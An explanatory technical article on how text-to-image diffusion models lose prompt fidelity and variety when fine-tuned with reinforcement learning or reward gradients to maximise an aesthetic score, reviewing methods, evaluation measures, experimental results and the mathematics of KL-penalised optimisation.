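# Semantic collapse in text-to-image models trained to maximise an aesthetic score

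## What is being trained, and what does "semantic collapse" mean?

Semantic collapse is a failure of text-to-image models, which generate pictures from a written prompt. It appears when developers keep training such a model to raise its pictures' score on an automatic measure of beauty. The pictures improve at first, but later they stop matching the prompt while the score keeps rising. Semantic collapse often occurs with diversity collapse, in which different prompts, or repeated attempts at one prompt, produce nearly the same picture.

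The problem became known in 2023 through experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model that anyone could download and retrain. Much of the evidence still comes from that model and the very similar version 1.5. Developers still train models to maximise aesthetic scores, but they now tend to combine them with other scores. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with separate scores for following the prompt, aesthetics and portraits.

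### From noise to picture

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. To train one, developers take a real image x₀, blend it with random noise ε, and have a neural network estimate the noise from the blend. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to shrink the squared error

‖ ε − ε̂(aₜx₀ + bₜε, t, c) ‖²

Here ε̂ is the network's estimate, t is the noise level, aₜ and bₜ are the proportions of the blend at that level, and c is the prompt in numerical form.

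Generation runs in the opposite direction. A routine called the sampler starts from an image of pure noise, x₅₀. The network estimates the noise in it, the sampler removes part of that noise, and the slightly cleaner image, x₄₉, goes back into the network. After 50 such steps, the result is a finished picture, x₀. The number of steps can be chosen freely, and *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) and *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) both used 50. In Black and colleagues' method, the network's output sets the centre of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over slightly cleaner images, and the sampler draws the next image from it at random. Clark and colleagues added no randomness after the initial noise, so a given noise image and prompt always produce the same picture.

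Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder network then expands the result into pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this design to reduce computation, because training a strong diffusion model directly on pixels often took hundreds of days of computing on a graphics processor.

The prompt enters at every step, by two routes. First, a text encoder turns it into vectors, and the denoising network combines these with the half-finished image in what engineers call cross-attention layers. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) places these layers at four resolutions in Stable Diffusion, from a coarse 8-by-8 grid to a 64-by-64 one, so the words can affect layout as well as detail. The second route is classifier-free guidance. The network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates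 the difference:

w · ε̂(xₜ, t, c) + (1 − w) · ε̂(xₜ, t)

Black and colleagues set w to 5, which gives five times the prompted estimate minus four times the unprompted one. Guidance amplifies the difference between the two estimates, so if further training made them equal, the formula would return that same estimate for any w, and the prompt would have no effect on the picture.

Many newer image models are flow models, which work in a closely related way. Training blends an image x₀ with noise ε along a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and the network learns the velocity along that line, ε − x₀. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the velocity back to t = 0. The standard flow sampler is deterministic, but the usual reinforcement-learning methods need random variation between attempts so that they can reward the ones that turned out well (McAllister,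 Aittala and colleagues, 2026, *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*). *Flow-GRPO* (2025) therefore adds fresh noise at each step, in a way that leaves the overall distribution of images at each noise level unchanged. It also cuts the sampler to 10 steps during training to save computing time, which produces poor images that are still good enough to learn from.

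### CLIP and the aesthetic score

The aesthetic scorer is built on an older model, CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space both encoders share. *Generative Models* (2026) gives a textbook-style account of the training step, in which the program takes a batch of N matched pairs and computes an N-by-N table of similarities between every image and every text. Training then raises the N entries for true pairs and lowers the rest. All embeddings have length one, so the similarity of two embeddings depends only on the angle between them. After training, the embedding of a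 raccoon photograph is close to that of the words "a raccoon" and far from that of "a teapot".

CLIP's text encoder supplies the prompt vectors for Stable Diffusion, and its image encoder supplies the input to the aesthetic predictor. Several of the measures that researchers use to check the results are also variants of CLIP.

An aesthetic predictor estimates how highly people would rate an image's looks. It takes only the image as input, so a picture of a wolf gets the same score whether the prompt asked for a wolf or a teapot. The most important predictor here comes from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets. People answered the question "How much do you like this image" on a scale from 1 to 10, and LAION fitted a linear function of the CLIP image embedding to their answers (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*).

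LAION wanted the score for sorting images. Its LAION-5B collection holds 2.37 billion images with English captions, too many for people to grade. Schuhmann reports that about 600 million of them score 5 or more, 12 million score 6 or more, and 625,000 (about one in 3,800) score 6.5 or more. The Stable Diffusion team trained version 1 on the images scoring 5 or more, so the predictor had already influenced the model before anyone trained it to maximise the score.

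But training places very different demands on a score than sorting does. A filter can only choose among existing pictures, most of them photographs and artworks made for other reasons. Training produces new pictures and keeps changing them in whatever direction raises the score. Black and colleagues measured an average score of 5.95 for Stable Diffusion's pictures of a wolf before such training and 6.63 after 20,000 scored images. Only one web image in several thousand scores that high, and later experiments reached 8.

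Developers accepted that risk, or overlooked it, because they had no direct way to train for what they wanted. Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of its training images, including the bad ones. The shorter training phase that follows has vague goals, such as more beautiful images, nicer composition and more expressive lighting. McAllister and colleagues point out that nobody can write this "true reward" down as a formula to optimise, so developers settle for a proxy reward, a measurable score that they hope covers most of it. The LAION predictor was an obvious candidate because it was free, took little compute to run, and was trained on human ratings.

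### Two ways to train on a reward

Call the score the reward, r. Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, then aims to maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(x₀, c) ]

which is the average reward over prompts c from some list and over the pictures x₀ that the model makes for them. The notation lets the reward depend on the prompt. The aesthetic predictor has no such input, so with it the expression reduces to r(x₀), and the prompt matters only through the pictures that the model happens to make for it. Researchers call the model as it stood before this training the reference model. They have two main families of methods for raising J.

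Policy-gradient fine-tuning comes from reinforcement learning and needs only the reward's value. The obstacle is that nobody can compute how likely a diffusion model is to produce a given finished picture, since countless paths through the noise lead to it. The likelihood of a single denoising step is easy, because each step is a draw from a known Gaussian. Black and colleagues therefore treat the making of one picture as a sequence of 50 decisions. The situation at each decision consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image; the action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals r(x₀, c). The gradient of the objective, which is the direction in which to change the weights, then becomes

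∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

Training generates pictures, scores them, and changes the weights so that the steps behind high-scoring pictures become more likely. All 50 steps get the same credit, whichever of them was responsible for the score. Black and colleagues ran this in rounds of 256 pictures and rescaled each reward by the running mean and spread for its prompt, so that a picture of a shark was compared with other pictures of sharks. They named the method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). Any number can serve as the reward, and besides the aesthetic score they trained on the size of the compressed image file and on a score based on a vision-language model's output.

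Reward backpropagation uses more information. The aesthetic predictor is a smooth function of the pixels, so its gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the score. The chain rule carries this gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps to the model's weights. Clark and colleagues call their version DRaFT, and it reached high LAION scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Following the gradient through all 50 steps takes a lot of memory, because the intermediate results of 50 passes through a large network must be stored or recomputed. They therefore follow it through only the last K steps, and found that K = 1 was the most compute-efficient. ReFL, an earlier related method, stops the sampler at a random late step, uses the network to predict the finished picture in a single step, and takes the gradient of the reward on that prediction.

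The other saving is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a general method for fine-tuning a model by training few parameters. Training leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that a layer that used to compute Wx now computes Wx + BAx. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, the value Clark and colleagues used in their aesthetic runs, B and A together hold 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. Setting BA to zero restores the reference model. LoRA works equally well with policy gradients, and later comparisons often use it for both families.

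### The two collapses

In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted that earlier experiments tended to end in unrecognisable content and reduced variety. They called the first outcome semantic collapse and the second diversity collapse. They illustrate both with images from four checkpoints of one DRaFT run on the LAION score. As the score rises, the images match their prompts less and turn into abstract textures, while their backgrounds and textures converge on a few similar patterns.

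Researchers observed these failures before the failures had names. Black and colleagues found that a model rewarded for large file sizes, rather than for a high aesthetic score, lost all recognisable content and produced noise. Clark and colleagues did use the aesthetic score, and reported that every method they tried first improved the images and then collapsed to very similar ones.

A model can lose diversity without losing the content of the prompt, for example by drawing the same handsome wolf every time it is asked for a wolf. In principle, a model could also ignore the prompt and still produce a different image each time. The two failures are harder to separate across prompts. If the images for "wolf", "snake" and "butterfly" become nearly identical, at least two of the three no longer show the right animal. So it matters whether a diversity score is measured on images for one prompt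 or for many.

Over-optimisation and reward hacking are broader terms. Over-optimisation means raising a proxy reward past the point where the results stop getting closer to what people want and start getting worse. Reward hacking means scoring highly by exploiting a gap between the proxy and what people want. For example, Black and colleagues rewarded a model for drawing the right number of animals, as judged by a vision-language model. It learned to write text resembling the number in the picture, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. The usual way to limit such behaviour is a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that discourages the model's outputs from moving away from those of the reference model.

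Semantic collapse under an aesthetic score is over-optimisation. Whether it is also reward hacking depends on which of two gaps one has in mind. The first is between the predictor's score and beauty as people judge it, since the abstract textures may score well without anyone liking them. The second is between beauty, even correctly measured, and what the user asked for. Xu and colleagues describe the second gap when they write that "a visually stunning image that ignores the specified content is a failed generation". A perfect judge of beauty would close only the first gap. McAllister and colleagues add a possibility that involves no exploitation, which is that whatever the reward does not measure can drift during this kind of training, possibly just from noise in the updates.

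*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses "semantic collapse" differently, to mean the contraction and distortion of prompt embeddings in models tuned to suppress harmful images. That tuning changes the text encoder but not the denoising network. Black and colleagues and Clark and colleagues trained the denoising network and left the text encoder unchanged, so the prompt embeddings in their experiments could not have contracted.

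### What the measures compare

Researchers track the two collapses with automatic measures because nobody can look at every image from every checkpoint. One set of measures covers prompt alignment, which is how well an image matches its prompt, and another covers diversity.

| Measure | What it compares | Takes the prompt as input |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | The CLIP embedding of an image with the CLIP embedding of its prompt | Yes |
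| ImageReward | An image and its prompt with learned human preferences | Yes |
| HPSv2 | The same, learned from annotators' choices between two images for one prompt | Yes |
| PickScore | The same, learned from choices that users of a web app made between images they had generated | Yes |
| LPIPS | Two images, by their features inside an image-recognition network | No |
| DreamSim | Two images, by features tuned to human judgements of visual similarity | No |
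| Vendi score | All the images in a set with one another | No |

CLIPScore is the simplest of the alignment measures, but it is coarse. ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore model human preference, and a person choosing between two pictures for the same prompt presumably weighs their looks as well as their content. Kang and colleagues nonetheless use all three to measure semantic collapse. HPSv2 scores fall in a narrow range. Clark and colleagues report an average of 0.27 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.35 for their best model, which they trained on HPSv2 itself. ImageReward scores can be negative or positive, and the averages for the fine-tuned models in one experiment by Kang and colleagues range from −1.69 to 1.14.

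LPIPS and DreamSim each measure the distance between two images. Kang and colleagues measure diversity by averaging that distance over pairs of generated images, so a falling average means the images are becoming more alike. The Vendi score is an estimate of how many effectively different images a whole set contains, calculated as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of the images' normalised similarity matrix. A set of 100 images scores 1 if they are all identical and 100 if they have nothing in common.

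The same measure can be the reward in one study and a check in another. Black and colleagues once trained on ImageReward and used the LAION predictor as a held-out scorer, a model left out of training and used to check whether a rise in reward reflects real improvement. Kang and colleagues trained on the LAION predictor and checked with ImageReward and HPSv2. The check is less reliable when the held-out scorer is closely related to the reward model, and some of these models are related. HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned versions of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, the model whose embeddings the LAION predictor takes as input.

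## What happens to the images as the aesthetic score rises?

Most of the evidence comes from one small test, in which the prompts are the names of 45 common animals, such as "cat" and "kangaroo", and the reward is the LAION score. Black and colleagues drew up the list for their 2023 experiments. Clark and colleagues reused it the same year, as did Kang and colleagues in 2025. Their results suggest a rough order: the style of the pictures changes first, then pictures of different animals start to look alike, and eventually the animals disappear.

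A prompt as short as "wolf" doesn't specify a photograph or a painting, so a model that switches from one to the other still satisfies it. If the prompt specified a style, the same switch would be a loss of content. Clark and colleagues saw this in a model they tuned on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION score. It sometimes produced detailed pictures for prompts that called for a simpler style.

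### From photographs to drawings

Before training, Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws these animals naturalistically. Black and colleagues found that training it with DDPO, their policy-gradient method, made it produce artistic drawings instead. This is unsurprising because the reward is LAION's predictor, which was fitted to 176,000 human ratings, and Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images are mostly artworks.

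Black and colleagues' table of aesthetic scores covers only the prompt "wolf", for which the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 over about 78 rounds of training. Each average comes from 50 pictures and has a standard error of 0.03, which implies that individual pictures typically differed from the average by about 0.2. The rise of 0.68 was more than three times that, so a typical wolf picture after training outscored nearly every one from before. They also tried universal guidance, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and steers each picture towards a higher score while the sampler makes it. This method reached only 6.14 and took almost two minutes per picture, compared with four seconds for the fine-tuned model.

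The early aesthetic results need correcting because, according to Clark and colleagues, the original DDPO experiments used a faulty implementation of the aesthetic reward. Kevin Black re-ran the experiments for their comparison, and DDPO reached an average of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. seashell123 (2023) had already noticed a mismatch while trying to repeat the experiment, and reported in *reproducing the aesthetic experiment*, a discussion thread attached to the DDPO code, that the reward started at 5.5, while the curve in the paper ended at 5.1. The 5.5 was probably right, since Kang and colleagues later measured 5.46 for the untrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same prompts. The figures for "wolf" also seem to belong to the corrected scale, because even their starting value of 5.95 is well above the end of the faulty curve.

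The bug in the reward may also have led the model to make line drawings. According to seashell123, the paper's model made "stylized line drawings", but neither the new run nor the code's reference results showed any. The current version of the paper refers to "artistic drawings" instead. It is therefore safer to conclude only that the pictures become less like photographs and more like art.

An informal replication from the same month suggests another early change. iScienceLuvr (2023), a programmer who had reimplemented DDPO, posted pictures from before and after training on the aesthetic score. One person replied that the tuned model had mostly eliminated legs. One remark about a few pictures is weak evidence, but it describes a plausible halfway stage in which the picture still shows the right animal, with part of its body missing or out of frame. An automatic alignment score might barely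 fall at that stage.

Other rewards can also cause a drift towards drawings. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" and rewarded the model when a vision-language model's description of the picture matched the prompt. Nearly all of those pictures also became more cartoon-like or artistic. The researchers suggest that animals doing human activities may appear mostly in cartoons in the pretraining data, or that the vision-language model may recognise simple, cartoon-like pictures more easily.

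The new style extends beyond the training prompts. Black and colleagues tested the aesthetic model on 38 animals that were not among the 45 used in training, and on 50 everyday objects, such as toasters and coffee cups. Scores rose for the new animals and, to a lesser degree, for the objects, so training had evidently changed how the model generates images in general. Such a change also tends to make images for different prompts look alike.

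Black and colleagues give no example of a model trained on the aesthetic reward whose images lost their subject. Their example of lost content comes from the incompressibility run, which rewarded large image files. Later work, including that of Kang and colleagues, cites the paper for unrecognisable content in general, so this distinction is easy to miss. The lack of an example does not show that DDPO preserved the subject under the aesthetic reward, because Black and colleagues inspected the checkpoints by hand and took their sample pictures from the last one before each model began to deteriorate. They left over-optimisation as a problem for future work.

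### The pictures converge

Clark and colleagues reached the later stages much sooner because DRaFT raises the LAION score much faster than DDPO. A training run on the aesthetic score lasted 2,000 steps of four pictures each, 8,000 in all, and took about an hour and a half on four Google TPU chips.

The model eventually settled on what Clark and colleagues call "a certain high-reward image". They classify this as reward hacking and blame deficiencies in the reward. It happened even when they randomly disabled up to 95% of the predictor's units during training. For the aesthetic runs, they describe the images becoming alike and do not report that the animals became unrecognisable.

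Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, separately measured how alike pictures were within a prompt and across prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used a list of 40 animals for training and generated 32 pictures for each prompt. LPIPS-P is the average LPIPS distance between pictures made for the same prompt, and LPIPS-A is the average over all pairs of pictures, whatever the prompt.

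LPIPS-A barely measures repetition within a prompt. If the evaluation uses the same 40 prompts, with 32 pictures for each, there are 818,560 possible pairs, and only 19,840 of them (2.4%) share a prompt. If a model drew 32 identical wolves, 32 identical snakes and so on, the average would fall by about 2.4% at most, provided the different animals still differed from one another as much as before. Kang and colleagues also pool their pictures, 32 for each of 45 prompts, so their diversity scores also come almost entirely from comparisons between different animals.

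In the runs by Lee and colleagues, LPIPS-A fell from 0.65 before training to 0.48 with DDPO and 0.46 with DRaFT. Pictures of different animals had therefore become more alike, and the samples suggest that they shared repetitive backgrounds, which both methods produced. Part of the fall may come from the change of style alone. If a model shows the animals in varied photographic settings before training and in a single painted style afterwards, the pooled average drops even if every animal remains distinct.

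The evidence for repetition within a prompt is mostly visual. Lee and colleagues plotted LPIPS-P and concluded that their method preserved diversity better than the older ones, but their table gives only LPIPS-A. Kang and colleagues compared pictures generated from the same prompt, for prompts including "bee", "cat" and "turtle", and found that the older methods tended to produce similar pictures there too.

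Images can start to converge while the animals in them are still recognisable, judging by the automatic scores. The clearest case is Stable Diffusion XL, a later model with 2.6 billion parameters, about three times as many as version 1.5. Kang and colleagues trained it with DRaFT and raised its average LAION score from 5.45 to 7.18. DreamSim diversity fell by a third, from 0.72 to 0.48, while ImageReward, a score based partly on the prompt, rose from 0.88 to 0.91.

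### The animal disappears

The main evidence for the final stage comes from Kang and colleagues, who used Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained on 64 pictures per step and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. No official code for DRaFT was available, so they adapted the code of AlignProp, a similar method. They followed each method until its average score first reached 8.0, a level at which they say the older methods show severe semantic collapse.

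As the animals dissolve into texture across the four DRaFT checkpoints, alignment (HPSv2 and ImageReward) and diversity (LPIPS and DreamSim) both decline. ReFL, an earlier method that also uses the reward's gradient, shows the same pattern of high aesthetic scores and sharp declines in alignment and diversity. DDPO did not reach a comparable aesthetic score in 500 steps, but its diversity still collapsed quickly.

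Those results appear as graphs. Kang and colleagues give exact figures for a harder test, in which training could consult the real LAION predictor only 15,360 times. They compared their own method with two others:

- SEIKO used the scores to fit its own imitation of the predictor, and then trained the image model by following the imitation's gradient. It came in two versions, UCB and Bootstrap, which differ in how they estimate the imitation's uncertainty.
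- PPO+KL, a policy-gradient method close to DDPO, trained directly on the real scores.

Both included a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. Training used the 45 familiar animals, but the test used six others: snail, hippopotamus, cheetah, crocodile, lobster and octopus.

The table lists these results alongside those from the runs by Lee and colleagues and the run on Stable Diffusion XL. TDPO is a policy-gradient method designed to limit over-optimisation. The diversity scores are based on comparisons among all pictures, including those made from different prompts.

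| Model and training | Source | LAION score | ImageReward | LPIPS | DreamSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, before training | Kang and colleagues | 5.46 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| SD 1.5, before training | Lee and colleagues | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | – |
| SD 1.5, TDPO | Lee and colleagues | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 | – |
| SD 1.5, DDPO | Lee and colleagues | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 | – |
| SD 1.5, DRaFT | Lee and colleagues | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 | – |
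| SD XL, before training | Kang and colleagues | 5.45 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| SD XL, DRaFT | Kang and colleagues | 7.18 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| SD 1.5, PPO+KL, six new animals | Kang and colleagues | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| SD 1.5, SEIKO-UCB, six new animals | Kang and colleagues | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| SD 1.5, SEIKO-Bootstrap, six new animals | Kang and colleagues | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

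On the six new animals, ImageReward ended far below zero in all of these runs. HPSv2 was 0.23 or 0.24, compared with 0.28 for the untrained model on the usual prompts. HPSv2 scores span a narrow range, so a drop of 0.04 is large. On a standard set of prompts, Clark and colleagues list an average of 0.236 for GLIDE, a 2021 image model, and 0.277 for an early version of Stable Diffusion XL. The gap between those two models is also about 0.04, although the standard prompts are different from the ones used here.

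SEIKO's results probably overstate the danger of the LAION score, because the image model could also exploit errors in the imitation of it. PPO+KL trained on the real score, so such errors can't explain its collapse. The collapse also appeared in images of animals that none of the methods had trained on, so the damage generalises, as the improvement in style did for Black and colleagues.

The animals do not disappear at any fixed aesthetic score. PPO+KL had lost most of its prompt alignment at an average score of 6.63, but Black and colleagues reported the same average for "wolf" and did not mention a collapse. The comparison in DRaFT is closer. Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.91 on ImageReward and version 1.5 scored 0.19, although their aesthetic scores were nearly the same.

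The difference between the two models may explain part of that gap, but chance matters too. For DDPO, Lee and colleagues report an average ImageReward of 0.27 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.01. This is possible only if at least one run scored 0.85 or higher and at least one scored −0.3 or lower. So at least one run was still close to the untrained model's 0.90, while another, with the same method, prompts and reward, had fallen below zero. Lee and colleagues say that they took the DDPO and DRaFT results from the last checkpoint before over-optimisation, but judging by ImageReward, some of the runs were already well past that point.

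The table also gives some evidence that the two collapses are separate. TDPO ended with the least diversity but the highest ImageReward of the three older methods that Lee and colleagues trained. This is only suggestive, because the runs vary so much. No run in the table shows the opposite, where the animals are lost but the pictures stay as varied as before.

### How reliable are the measurements?

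The two sets of measurements from 2025 are not fully independent. Several researchers, most of them at KAIST in South Korea, worked on both papers, and each paper compares a new method with the older ones as baselines. The researchers used official code and recommended settings where these existed, but people proposing a new method have little reason to search for settings that would delay the baselines' collapse.

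A more basic problem is that the alignment scores partly measure looks. Kang and colleagues treat the aesthetic score as independent of the alignment scores, but their results suggest that they are related. In this experiment their method trained only on the LAION score, yet it also raised ImageReward from 0.93 to 1.14 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. When the whole prompt is "cat" and the model already draws cats, alignment can hardly improve, so better looks probably account for most of that rise.

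This can distort the results in either direction. Early in training, prettier pictures could hide a small loss of content, so the Stable Diffusion XL images may be missing more than their steady ImageReward suggests. Later, people would presumably dislike an abstract smear whether or not it was meant to be a wolf, so an ImageReward of −1.69 reflects ugliness as well as a missing animal. HPSv2 has the same problem to some extent, although Clark and colleagues note that its annotators were told to consider how well each picture matched the prompt. Lee and colleagues also tracked CLIPScore, which helps because it does not come from human preferences. They report that alignment fell sharply for the older methods on both CLIPScore and ImageReward.

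But CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore are all based on CLIP, as is the LAION predictor. If CLIP's encoder misrepresents a picture, the error could raise both the reward and the held-out score. Such errors do occur. When Clark and colleagues used CLIP similarity itself as the reward, the similarity rose but the pictures eventually got worse. Shared errors would tend to hide a collapse, however, by keeping the held-out scores high while the reward rose. Those scores fell anyway, so the true loss of content may be larger than they indicate.

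Of the diversity measures, LPIPS more easily gives a misleading result. It compares the features of two pictures position by position, so it is sensitive to fine texture and exact placement. Two fields of random noise look the same to a person but differ almost everywhere in detail. A model that had degenerated into noise, as in the incompressibility run, could therefore appear diverse. Clark and colleagues met a related problem when they added LPIPS diversity to the reward. The pictures in each batch became more varied but also overly stylised, and the aesthetic score got worse.

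DreamSim, whose developers tuned it to human judgements of similarity, may be a better guide. On Stable Diffusion XL it fell by 33%, while LPIPS fell by 17%. The two scales are not directly comparable, but one would expect this pattern if differences in surface texture kept LPIPS from falling as far while the pictures became more alike.

Comparisons between methods need equal reward as well as good measures, because a method can seem to avoid collapse just because it has raised the aesthetic score less. Lee and colleagues show DDPO at a score of 6.83 and DRaFT at 7.22. Equal training time does not fix this when one method raises the score much faster than the other. Kang and colleagues handle this better by plotting alignment and diversity against the aesthetic score, so readers can compare methods at the same score.

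Even equal scores can reflect different gains if the prompts differ. Before fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 5.95 on "wolf", about half a point more than version 1.5 averages over all 45 animals, so a wolf at 6.63 has gained less than an average animal with the same score. PPO+KL's 6.63 is for another set of prompts, the six new animals, and Kang and colleagues give no starting score for these.

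Human ratings would settle many of these doubts, but very few exist for models trained on the aesthetic score. *ImageReward* (Xu, 2023) reports extensive human evaluations of ReFL, but those models were trained on ImageReward scores. Black, Clark, Kang and their colleagues report no human ratings for their aesthetic runs, and Lee and colleagues base their comparison on automatic scores and sample pictures. The human evidence therefore consists mainly of what the researchers saw in the pictures. Kang and colleagues do print some uncurated samples, including ones for "frog" and "bee", which readers can inspect for themselves.

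A simple, direct test would be to show people the pictures without the prompts and ask which of the 45 animals each one depicts. If a model had lost its subjects completely, people would be right about one time in 45. The test would also show what share of pictures no longer depict the right animal at each aesthetic score. An average ImageReward cannot show this, because an average of 0.2 could mean that every picture had become somewhat worse, or that some were still good while the rest had turned into texture.

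## Why would maximising a score that ignores the prompt erase the prompt?

Suppose a model draws wolves for "wolf" and snakes for "snake", and someone swaps the two sets of pictures. The average reward, J, stays the same because the aesthetic score ignores the prompt. The objective therefore does not reward drawing the right animal for each prompt. The model learned to match them in pretraining, and fine-tuning preserves that match only where it does not prevent a higher score.

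With an aesthetic reward, the objective is

J = E[ Σₓ p(x|c) r(x) ]

where p(x|c) is the probability that the model produces image x for prompt c, and the expectation runs over prompts. (For real images the sum is an integral.) For any one prompt, the sum is a weighted average of scores. An average cannot exceed its largest member, and it equals the largest member only if all the weight is there. So the best possible model puts all its probability on the top-scoring images. Because r(x) is the same function for every prompt, those are the same images for every prompt. If a single image x* scores highest, the best model produces x* whatever the user types.

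Information theory gives this loss a size. The mutual information between picture and prompt is

I(x; c) = H(c) − H(c|x)

which is the uncertainty about the prompt before seeing the picture, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For 45 equally likely animal prompts it is log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, if every picture identifies its animal. It is zero if the model always draws x*. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports something close to this end point for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with prompts such as "cat" and "dog". The LAION predictor gave high scores even when the images were almost identical regardless of the prompt.

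The argument does not determine what x*, the top-scoring picture, shows. If it were a wolf, the model would draw wolves for "snake" and "bee" too, and one prompt in 45 would still get the right animal. That would fit the near-identical pictures that Clark and colleagues' model settled on. To explain the abstract textures that Kang and colleagues saw, we would also need to know why textures score higher than animals.

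### Variety belongs to a set of images

Variety disappears for a different reason. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that the expected reward is linear in the model's output distribution, while diversity is a property of the whole distribution.

A small case shows why linearity matters. Model A always draws picture a, model B always draws picture b, and both pictures score 7. A third model that draws each of them half the time also averages 7, so the objective gives it no credit for the mixture. Now measure variety with DreamSim diversity, which Passaro and colleagues write, for embeddings z of length one, as

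Div(p) = 1 − ‖ E[z] ‖²

Models A and B each have a diversity of 0. If the embeddings of a and b are at right angles, the mixed model has a diversity of 0.5. But an average of per-image scores that gave A and B 0 would also give the mixed model 0, because its average is the mean of its two halves. So scoring images one at a time can't measure this diversity, however good the judge is.

A fixed bonus for unusual pictures would fail too, because the model could produce the same unusual picture every time. The bonus has to change with what the model currently draws. Passaro and colleagues give the example of lowering a picture's reward the more it resembles the average of the model's other pictures.

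If the reward r(x, c) depends on the prompt, the best picture may differ from prompt to prompt. If it differs for every prompt, the pictures again carry 5.5 bits of information about the prompt, but the model still produces only one picture for each prompt.

A reward that ignores the prompt should make pictures more alike across prompts as well as within each prompt. Lee and colleagues measured a fall in LPIPS-A that is consistent with this, since it came almost entirely from comparisons between different animals.

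### How a KL penalty changes the optimum

Real training often includes a KL penalty. For each prompt, the objective becomes

Σₓ p(x|c) r(x) − α Σₓ p(x|c) log[ p(x|c) / p_ref(x|c) ]

where p_ref is the reference model's distribution and α sets the strength of the penalty. Kang and colleagues use an objective of this kind, but they add up a penalty for every denoising step. Passaro and colleagues note that such a sum is an upper bound on the penalty for finished images, so the formula below describes an ideal case.

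The solution is

p*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z(c)

where Z(c) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms, solve for r(x) and put the result back into the objective. It becomes α log Z(c) − α KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on the fine-tuned model. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when p and p* are identical, so p* is the best choice.

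The factor exp(r(x)/α) is the same for every prompt, so any remaining connection between picture and prompt comes from p_ref alone. A smaller α lets this factor outweigh p_ref.

Suppose there are two equally likely prompts, "wolf" and "snake". For each, the reference model produces a plain photo of the animal with probability 0.90, a painting of it with probability 0.0999, or an abstract texture with probability 0.0001. The photo scores 5, the painting 6 and the texture 8. The texture is the same for both prompts.

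At α = 0.5, the painting's one-point lead over the photo multiplies its weight by e², about 7.4, and the texture's three-point lead multiplies its weight by e⁶, about 403. The weights become 0.90 for the photo, 0.738 for the painting and 0.040 for the texture. Dividing by their total gives shares of 53.6%, 44.0% and 2.4%. A photo or a painting identifies which of the two prompts the user typed, which is one bit of information, while a texture is equally likely under either prompt and gives none. The average information in bits therefore equals the share of pictures that are not textures.

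| α | Photo | Painting | Texture | Average score | Information about the prompt (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 5.10 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 76.7% | 23.1% | 0.2% | 5.24 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 53.6% | 44.0% | 2.4% | 5.51 | 0.976 |
| 0.25 | 4.0% | 24.1% | 72% | 7.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 4.3% | 95% | 7.91 | 0.05 |

Style changes first. Between the reference model and α = 0.5, the share of pictures that are paintings rises from a tenth to almost half, while the prompt keeps almost all of its influence. At α = 0.5, only about one picture in 40 is a texture. At α = 0.25, nearly three in four are.

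The switch is abrupt because reward differences enter through an exponential. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the penalty strength at which two outputs become equally likely:

α = [ r(x₂) − r(x₁) ] / [ log p_ref(x₁) − log p_ref(x₂) ]

In a simulation with two high-reward regions, the formula predicted that the preferred region would change at 0.132, and it changed between 0.15 and 0.10. For the example, the formula predicts that the painting overtakes the photo at α = 0.45 and the texture overtakes the painting at α = 0.29.

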